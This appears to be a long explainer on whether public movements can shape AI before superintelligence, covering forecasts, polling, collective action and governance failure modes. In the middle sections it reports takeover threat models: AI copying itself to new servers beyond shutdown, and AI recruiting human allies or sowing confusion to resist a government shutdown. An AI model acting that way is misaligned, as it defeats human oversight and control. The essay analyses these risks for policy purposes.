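# Can a mass of people coordinate fast enough to shape AI before superintelligence arrives?

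## What would it mean for a mass of people to shape AI in time?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing fast, and a handful of companies set most of the pace. Many people outside those companies want to slow, stop, regulate or speed up its development. Any of these groups would have to act in large numbers, because a single voter or customer has almost no influence over companies this large. They would also have to succeed while people can still influence how AI develops.

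People usually take the deadline to be the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and scientific creativity. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, but many leading AI companies say they aim to build it in the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition opened in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit.

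In the United States, "superintelligence" now has other meanings too, which matter to anyone reading a poll or a bill. In September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the new term keeps the old legal meaning, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. This definition is broad enough to include spam filters. In Congress, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people at a broad range of tasks is much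 easier than far surpassing them at nearly all tasks, and some of today's best models arguably do it already.

### Who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. General models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can write, program and reason about almost any subject, unlike software made for one job. Few companies build frontier models. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, covers the five largest: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though the estimate misses some chips. It also found that OpenAI and Anthropic own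 very little of the computing power they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. A government could therefore in principle restrain them through those cloud companies.

Advanced model development and large-scale computing are also concentrated in a few countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute. American developers released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers released 30, as Quartz reported from the survey. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese model by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI. A decision that applied to half a dozen firms and the American and Chinese governments would therefore cover most of the frontier. If it applied only to the American side, Chinese developers would be close behind and free to continue.

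### From a shared opinion to a binding decision

Collective action is people working together for a shared benefit, where the result depends on how many take part. For example, suppose twenty households share a private road full of potholes, and repairing it would cost £10,000, or £500 each. A smooth road is worth £800 to every household, so if all twenty pay, each comes out £300 ahead. But one household's £500 mends only a twentieth of the road, which is worth £40 to each household. Whatever the neighbours do, a household is better off keeping its £500 and driving on the stretches they mend. This is called free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. If every household reasons this way, the potholes stay, even though all twenty want them repaired.

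AI companies are in much the same position as the households. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes a situation in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, but all end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The labs therefore want neutral, government-backed guidance, with a way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, Fortune (2026) reported. A public campaign over AI thus has to solve its own collective action problem to get companies, and then countries, to solve theirs.

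The road example also shows the steps between wanting something and getting it. At first all twenty households share the opinion that the road needs repair, but nothing happens. If they gather one Saturday to complain, they are a crowd, and they go home by evening. If they elect a treasurer, pick a contractor and meet again next month, they become a small organised movement, able to keep up a demand and change tactics when it fails. The repair is assured once a decision binds every household, such as a charge that a court will enforce against any household that refuses.

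Many people share the opinion that AI development should be restrained. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) says 64% to 69% of Americans support a pause in development, and the petition against superintelligence had 71,390 signatures in one count. Signing a petition does slightly more than answering a pollster, because a signature is public. The Future of Life Institute wrote its statement to create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. But signing doesn't commit anyone to further action.

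Crowds have formed too, and at least one has an organisation behind it. In March 2026, Stop The AI Race (2026) called a march past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its organisers had already put their main demand to Google DeepMind at a protest in September 2025. By their account, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January that he would be open to it, and they took his answer to the other three companies. Nobody has shown that the protest prompted his answer, but a crowd without organisers could not have followed it up.

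Binding decisions are much rarer. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that six companies signed an accord on AI safety at the White House in September 2026, which Trump called "morally binding". The one-page text provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but the companies police themselves, so it holds only as long as they choose to keep it. Such promises have lapsed before. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes a 2023 pledge by Anthropic to pause its work if the technology outran its safeguards. Stop The AI Race reports that the company dropped the commitment in February 2026. The bill from Sanders, a senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a representative from Texas, has not become law. If it did, it would be legally binding, and a person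 who broke it could face 20 years in prison and a company the "corporate death penalty".

### What people want done with AI

"Shaping" AI can mean several aims that partly contradict one another. The most restrictive is a ban on superintelligence. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's statement want superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban, and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place.

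Such a halt is a pause, in which developers stop training more capable frontier models for a set time or until certain conditions are met. In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI asks developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, an OpenAI model long since surpassed, until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. The group wants individual countries to start immediately, but its real demand is a global pause because it doesn't expect any country to hold back for long while others continue.

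A conditional pause is a developer's or a country's promise to pause if the others credibly do the same, so that nobody has to go first. Stop the AI Race asks the chief executive of every major AI company to make this promise. Sloan, a writer who joined the group's July march, was drawn by the "elegance" of the demand and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general (*Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, 2026). The promise commits a chief executive to very little until every rival has made it, so it is easy to ask for and fairly easy to give. The difficulty is making the pause credible, since somebody has to check that the rivals have stopped.

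Regulation lets AI development continue under rules. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first and that its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He does want to slow down, though, and proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, AI systems that speed up their own development, and the overall pace of the frontier. Supporters of regulation can disagree about who should write it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the worry about a commercial race but objects to letting the industry, and the company now winning, regulate themselves.

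Others care most about who gains from AI. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a law that ensures "the safety and prosperity of the American people" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). Including prosperity makes permission to build a bargaining chip over how the proceeds are divided. But this is a modest part of the bill, and the official title of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) mentions only protection from AI's dangers.

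Finally, some people want more speed. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* summarises the federal government's plan to encourage AI by removing regulations and weighing each state's "AI climate" in funding decisions. Basu reported that Trump has since promised not to "stifle" the technology. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that tight control would mean "abandoning our values". The group that favours speed could be large, because roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios, and people with savings in the market have a reason to resist a slowdown.

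A poll or march of everyone worried about AI shows little about which decision they would back. Their aims would also take different amounts of time to achieve. An order to a few companies to stop training could take effect within days if they obeyed it, while an agency with inspectors needs a budget, a building and staff who understand the models.

### How the time adds up

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Amodei writes that only four years ago AI models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that today they do most of the programming at the leading AI firms. His comparison treats political delay as one thing, but a mass of people would face delays at several points.

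Mobilisation time runs from the first public alarm to mass participation. Decision time runs from mass participation to a binding decision by a government or a company, and implementation time from that decision to its effect on what companies build. Against these stands the window, the time left in which restraint or steering can still work. It may close before superintelligence arrives. For mass action to succeed,

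mobilisation time + decision time + implementation time < window.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the public alarm starts today and the window is 36 months. People need 18 months to mobilise, legislators need 14 to pass a law, and officials need 10 to put it into effect. If each stage waits for the one before, the total is 42 months and the law takes effect six months too late. If legislators instead start work in month 10, while the movement is still growing, and officials start hiring in month 20, before the final vote, the law takes effect in month 30, six months before the window closes.

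| Work (invented figures) | One after another | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilising the public | months 0 to 18 | months 0 to 18 |
| Reaching a decision | months 18 to 32 | months 10 to 24 |
| Putting it into effect | months 32 to 42 | months 20 to 30 |

The law takes effect in month 30, with six months to spare, even though nobody has worked any faster. By the definitions above, decision time has fallen from 14 months to 6 and implementation time from 10 to 6, because part of each job was done early. Some of this overlap already exists. Members of Congress have drafted bills on superintelligence without waiting for a mass movement to demand them.

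Nobody knows how long the window is, so the result has to be a probability. Suppose three equally credible forecasters put it at 24, 36 and 60 months. The 42-month schedule succeeds only if the 60-month forecast is right, a chance of one in three. The 30-month schedule also succeeds if the 36-month forecast is right, which doubles the chance.

The window can also change length. If a twelve-month pause took effect in month 30 and actually stopped progress, a 36-month window would become 48 months, long enough for a slower law that needed 42. Faster development would shorten the window. If the alarm began some time ago, the total time needed includes only the mobilisation still to come.

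People who accept roughly this way of counting still reach very different conclusions. Some think mass action is both necessary and possible. They argue that companies and governments racing each other will not stop on their own, and that only a large public can give politicians enough reason to support restraint. They point out that there are few developers and that much of the public already agrees with them.

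Others would rather put the effort into smaller groups that can act sooner, because they expect the chance to shape AI to pass before a mass movement wins anything. Some also fear that winning would give China the lead or protect the biggest companies from competition. The Next Web reported the same objections to the AI insiders' letter of July 2026.

A third group believes superintelligence is decades away or may never come. They think elections, courts and ordinary legislation can therefore keep up, and that a campaign based on a deadline of a few years risks producing rushed, bad laws.

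## How much time is there?

In November 2026 several forecasters brought forward their dates for very powerful AI, mainly in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had investigated whether Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, as Lorica recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that more computing power didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

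If AI keeps taking over the work of improving AI, each generation of models may arrive sooner than the last. A legislature would still need its usual time to debate and vote.

### Forecasts from late 2026

The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., November 2026) forecasts two milestones on that path. The first is the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers working without AI. All six authors think this will probably happen in 2027. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task, and they put the chance of that before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Superintelligence, which far surpasses people, would come later, though perhaps not much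 later.

Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so anyone planning a campaign can use them as a baseline for what would happen if it achieved nothing.

Most of the forecasting methods gave a date for the first milestone in the second half of 2027. The earliest date, February 2027, came from the full model, using only the simulated futures that matched METR's result. The latest, mid-2028, came from extending AI company employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work.

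The group had already moved its dates earlier twice in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates only slightly earlier, but the November change was much larger.

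The starkest warning came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, once ran the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In Toronto that month, he opened a series of lectures by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. The lectures' host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, said superintelligence was closer than expected (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026).

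Christiano gave numbers a few days later, in an interview that Patel published as *Paul Christiano* (2026). He put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about one in three if development doesn't slow. He thought the risk of a takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if companies proceeded at full speed. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports a three-year risk of near 50% if the companies take no proactive steps. The one-year takeover risk is lower than the one-year chance of superintelligence partly because people might keep control of a superintelligence they build.

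### How AI research could speed itself up

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of progress implies a much larger increase in how fast the researchers work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that progress used to run at one unit a year, half from each source. If it doubles to two units a year while computing power grows at its old rate, better methods must supply one and a half units, three times as much as before. Cotra's own range is two to three times.

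Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and also computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, which gives

rate of finding better methods = √(research labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power is fixed, doubling the rate of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the labour gain must now be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. If the gains keep compounding, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

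The equal weighting is a guess, and the result depends on it. If experiments counted for two-thirds and labour for one-third, doubling the rate would take eight times the labour, and each further gain in labour would add less. A shortage of chips for experiments could then hold back even very fast AI researchers.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measured one part of this process, research judgement, which is the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. An AI model designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent, the same in every test, ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, some recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, attempted the tasks under the same limits. If the best expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a result and a model needed 20, the model scored 2.

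Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Frontier models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled every three months since. At that rate, scores would rise sixteenfold in a year. But the confidence interval for the more recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, so the rise could be anywhere from fivefold to 130-fold.

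Jaffe and Sherburn got a quite different result when they ignored the computing power used and compared only the quality of the final results. By this measure, models improved steadily, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The speed at which models reached a good answer was improving much faster than the quality of their answers. The tasks also had fast, clear scoring, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring on four tasks, the scores of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

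None of the 540 AI submissions that were categorized contained an invented component, but none of the human experts' submissions did either, so this result does not prove that the models lag behind human researchers.

Jaffe and Sherburn then put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, as it stood before the November update. The model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that judgement in real frontier research improves as fast as it does on their eight small tasks.

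| Source | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures model, before TasteVal | Superintelligence | Median of mid-2030 |
| Same model with the trend from Jaffe and Sherburn | Superintelligence | Median of late 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that can replace a company's human ones | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
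| Christiano, in Patel | Superintelligence | About a one in three chance within a year |
| Cotra, simple extrapolation | Superintelligence | Within a year |

These dates can replace the invented forecasts used earlier to test the two schedules for passing a law. If work starts in December 2026, the 30-month schedule ends in mid-2029 and the 42-month schedule in mid-2030. If the median is mid-2030, the slower schedule has about an even chance of finishing before superintelligence. If the median is late 2028, both have less than an even chance. If Christiano is right about the next year, any plan that needs longer than a year has at least a one-in-three chance of failing.

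### The case for slower change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think forecasts like these misunderstand what kind of thing AI is. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world as people learned to use them. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species, a highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent entity. A few months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they clarified that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

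Electricity is a good example of the delay they have in mind. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and the work done in them. A hospital or bank that buys an AI system today likewise has to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. If AI's effects can spread only as fast as organizations make these changes, elections and ordinary laws have time to keep up.

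Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, on 10 November, the same day the AI Futures Project released its new dates. They accept that advanced AI could transform society, but expect "the speed of human and organizational change" to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do. They have also founded a non-profit to gather evidence on the question, including whether AI can keep improving itself.

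That last item is the main exception to their view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI improving itself. Narayanan took that possibility seriously but denied that any milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. METR's findings about Anthropic, published four months later, bear directly on this exception.

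AI has recently advanced faster than many people forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026.

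Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among those who most underestimated AI progress. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. What they expected within six months took six to 18 months. If forecasts of superintelligence within a year need the same correction, it will take one to three years.

Forecasters who expected fast progress have also overestimated its speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. Large effects on economic output and employment haven't appeared either, as Todd had expected. Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts this combination of rapid progress on tests and slow economic change.

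The newest forecasts also rely heavily on METR's report. Lifland and colleagues name it as the biggest single reason for their change, and Cotra starts from the same finding, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed, depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, according to Lorica. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check it. The most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, run less than three months earlier, had put the chance of an acceleration this large at less than 4%, so either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high.

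The dispute is partly about whether AI could become uncontrollable before it is widely adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe how AI spreads through offices, schools and hospitals. Christiano argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for people to control, even if most offices had barely changed. If he is right, slow adoption gives people very little extra time. But if AI needs long experience of the outside world to become that capable, slow adoption would slow AI's progress too.

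One to four years is a reasonable range to plan for, though superintelligence could take much longer to arrive. A campaign that needs ten years would fail under every forecast in the table.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

The window for shaping AI could close well before superintelligence arrives, because governments could become unable to stop dangerous AI even if they all agreed to try. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists obstacles that could leave them in this position. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to advanced AI development, so he has a reason to stress urgency. His list is still useful because he explains how each obstacle would work.

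Barnett starts from a plan for restraint based on a draft international agreement. Governments would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips as factories make them. They would also restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade, and inspect one another. Barnett then describes four groups of ways the plan could fail, 15 in all.

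The hardware group concerns the location of chips, which inspectors must know for monitoring to work. Most AI computing power is now in a fairly small number of large data centres, but smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips more widely. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips in secret or keep them at military sites closed to inspectors.

The limit on training could also fail even if inspectors found every large cluster. Developers might learn to train one model across many small clusters, each below the legal size. Better methods might let a small cluster do what once took a huge one. Or a model might gain dangerous abilities from being run for longer, with no new training.

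A dangerous model is even harder to contain once it exists. Training a frontier model can take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest openly available models are about one terabyte each, which fits on a portable hard drive. Training also leaves many copies on many chips, so a company that deleted a model would have trouble proving to a rival country that no copy was left. If somebody releases the model, or if it can copy itself to new servers, governments may have no practical way to shut it down.

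The political group covers cases where restraint is technically possible but governments won't attempt it. People may come to depend on AI, companies may gain more influence, and countries may refuse inspections or doubt that anyone will punish cheating. A war between the United States and China could end talks.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
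| Hardware | Cheating on chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips | None |
| Training limits | None | Training across small clusters; failed limits on research | Better training methods; new kinds of AI and longer running |
| Dangerous models | None | None | Development; release; release of models that run on their own |
| Politics | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI and support for it; geopolitical change | None |

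Barnett rates four of the 15 as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible. Three of the four reversible ones are political, and a mass movement is best placed to change those. Voters can replace a government that refuses inspections, but they can't make researchers forget a better training method or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A movement that wins the political argument late could therefore find little left to restrain.

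Better training methods show how quickly this could happen. Estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a given ability falls range from threefold to 60-fold a year, according to Barnett. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips today. The number needed after *t* years is

100,000 ÷ *r*ᵗ,

where *r* is the yearly reduction. At threefold a year, four years reduce the number to 100,000 ÷ 81, or about 1,200 chips. At 60-fold a year, two years reduce it to 100,000 ÷ 3,600, or about 28.

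| Years from now | Chips needed at threefold a year | Chips needed at 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | about 33,000 | about 1,700 |
| 2 | about 11,000 | about 28 |
| 3 | about 3,700 | less than one |
| 4 | about 1,200 | less than one |

Inspectors could probably find 1,200 chips in one building, but 28 would fit in a cupboard. A single chip would be enough after about ten and a half years at the slower rate, or less than three years at the faster one.

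The example assumes that the ability stays fixed, that the training run takes the same time and that the reduction continues at the same rate every year. It also assumes that chips don't improve and that the savings work as well on small clusters as on large ones. Better chips would make the numbers fall faster. But a small cluster may lack the memory to train a large model, and progress at 60-fold a year may not last two years. A pause could also slow the decline if it covered research on training methods as well as training runs. Without limits on that research, Barnett writes, a pause would probably work for only a few months.

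Barnett gives no dates or probabilities, so the analysis can't show that the window will close before superintelligence arrives. Barnett also requires near certainty that no country is secretly training a dangerous model. A government that would settle for requiring company reports or making companies liable for harm needs less control over chips, and could still act after the window had closed.

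Christiano has further reasons to expect the time for coordination to run out early. He told Patel that once AI starts improving itself quickly, slowing down will be painful because the companies' security is too weak. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, somebody might well steal the system or the methods behind it. The company would then have given up its lead without keeping anyone safe. Christiano also warned that AI could create confusion while a government tried to shut it down, as Gibbs reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026). It might recruit human allies or set people with different aims against each other. People might not know whether the AI, the government or a company was to blame, and would then have trouble deciding whom to protest against.

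### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it has become hard to change. In the early years of the car, for instance, a city could easily have planned its streets around trams, but few people foresaw the traffic. A century later the traffic is obvious, but suburbs, jobs and shops depend on cars.

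The dilemma makes mass action over AI difficult both early and late. At first, organisers have to ask people to give up real benefits because of harms most of them have never seen. Later, the harms may be clear enough to draw large protests, but by then businesses, armies and investors may depend on AI.

The right time to act could also be harder to judge with AI than it was with cars. Traffic grew visibly over decades, whereas nobody knows in advance what a new model will be able to do. Barnett warns that people may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Waiting for a clear signal is therefore risky, but so is acting early, because a ban based on a mistaken fear would deprive people of useful medicines and other benefits.

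Barnett proposes taking modest steps now that keep stronger ones possible. Governments would track chips, keep chip-making in few hands, develop ways to monitor data centres, require companies to report what their models can do, and start talks between the United States and China. These steps would not stop AI development, but they would leave governments able to stop it later, so a movement that won only these measures would gain time to argue for more. Supporters of the slower-change view would put more effort into making society resilient to harms, which helps most if the harms arrive gradually and people have time to recover from each one.

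### How citizens could lose their leverage

Restraint also depends on whether ordinary people can still put pressure on those in power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose this ability bit by bit, without any AI system seizing control. They argued that institutions serve people because people can refuse to cooperate. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so those in charge have to take some account of what these people want.

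AI could weaken companies' and governments' need for people. A company whose rivals cut costs with AI has to do the same or lose business, even if its managers would rather keep their staff. A government that raises most of its money from AI companies depends less on taxes from wages, and one with automated offices and weapons depends less on the loyalty of officials and soldiers. Each change may look sensible by itself, but together they leave people less able to apply pressure by withholding their work, taxes or loyalty.

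Suppose a strike by 1,000 dockers shuts a port and costs its owner £10 million a week. If AI-run machines take over nine-tenths of the work, the same strike stops only the remaining tenth and costs perhaps £1 million a week. The dockers still have the right to strike, but the owner has much less reason to negotiate. The staff of AI companies could face the same problem sooner than most workers, since AI already does much of their work.

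Each loss could also make the others worse. Companies that need fewer workers have more money to spend on lobbying, and a government that needs fewer taxpayers has less reason to resist those companies. AI that writes the news and keeps people company could shape what the public wants. People might keep voting while their votes had less and less effect.

This process could happen even if superintelligence doesn't arrive soon, as on Narayanan and Kapoor's slower timetable, if organisations spent twenty years replacing workers with AI that never far surpassed anyone. It could also change how to read Barnett's political group. Barnett rates company influence as reversible, but people can reverse it only while governments and companies still need them as voters, workers and customers.

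The process doesn't seem to have gone far. AI hasn't yet had large effects on employment, so most people can still strike, and most governments still need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weaker for voting, because a country can keep counting the votes of people whose work it no longer needs. Large job losses could also turn the public against further AI development, as Barnett notes, while people who had lost their jobs could still vote and march.

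## Why do so few of the people who want slower AI act on it?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% answered "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. That share of all American adults is about 170 million people. They can still vote, strike and march, but protests over AI have drawn a tiny fraction of them.

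### What the pollsters asked

The majority looks solid. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% of people in the same poll called the pace about right and 8% called it too slow. Pew Research Center had reached nearly the same figure in February. Its *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts "too quickly" at 63%, even though 16% of people answered "not sure".

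It is less clear what people want done. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, asked adults to choose among four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent said the companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it.

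Support for a halt looks much larger when pollsters don't offer a milder choice. In Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), an online survey of 1,004 likely voters, 69% agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and 9% disagreed. Common Dreams reported that when the polling firm Data for Progress described the Sanders and Casar bill to more than 1,300 likely voters, over two-thirds agreed with it. These questions concern superintelligence as well as today's AI, so the answers don't contradict Quinnipiac's. But organisers who call a march for a ban because of the 69% figure may find that many of the people who agreed would have preferred a slowdown.

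The institute, which campaigns for a ban, also asked voters to choose between two visions of AI. One combined human control with protection for children, strong privacy rights and accountable companies, and the other combined fast progress with light rules. Voters preferred the first by 80% to 10%, but a parent who cared only about protecting children from chatbots would have chosen it too.

Quinnipiac's most quoted question was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The question is only about a potential threat, and a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. In the same poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

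Because wording matters this much, Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the research website Our World in Data. Roser used only surveys that recruited people at random and left out online panels that anyone can join. In one such panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed.

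The table shows four of the five surveys. Its Annenberg percentages come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. In the fifth survey, by Gallup, only 9% of 3,270 adults gave a positive answer.

| Pollster and date (2026) | Adults | Question, in short | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | Does more AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 9% |
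| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | Will AI do more harm or more good? | 55% | 34% |
| Annenberg, June and July | 1,320 | What effect will AI have on the country over the next decade? | 42% | 17% |
| Ipsos, October | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 17% "extremely bad" | 2% "extremely good" |

Pew's positive figure is low partly because 37% of people chose a middle answer. Quinnipiac's harm-or-good question left less room for a middle answer, and its positive share was almost four times as high. Opinion has also become more negative. In 2021, about two people were more concerned than excited for every one who was more excited, and by 2026 the ratio was over five to one.

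Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in most countries. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* shows that 35% of Americans see AI's present impact as negative and 10% as positive, while most see it as mixed. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. A movement that grew only where people are already worried would put no pressure on many governments.

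### AI's place among voters' priorities

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, whatever their opinion of it. Eileen Yam, who studies public attitudes to science at Pew, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that AI is not "very front of mind" for the general public. On some questions about AI, around a fifth of people say they aren't sure.

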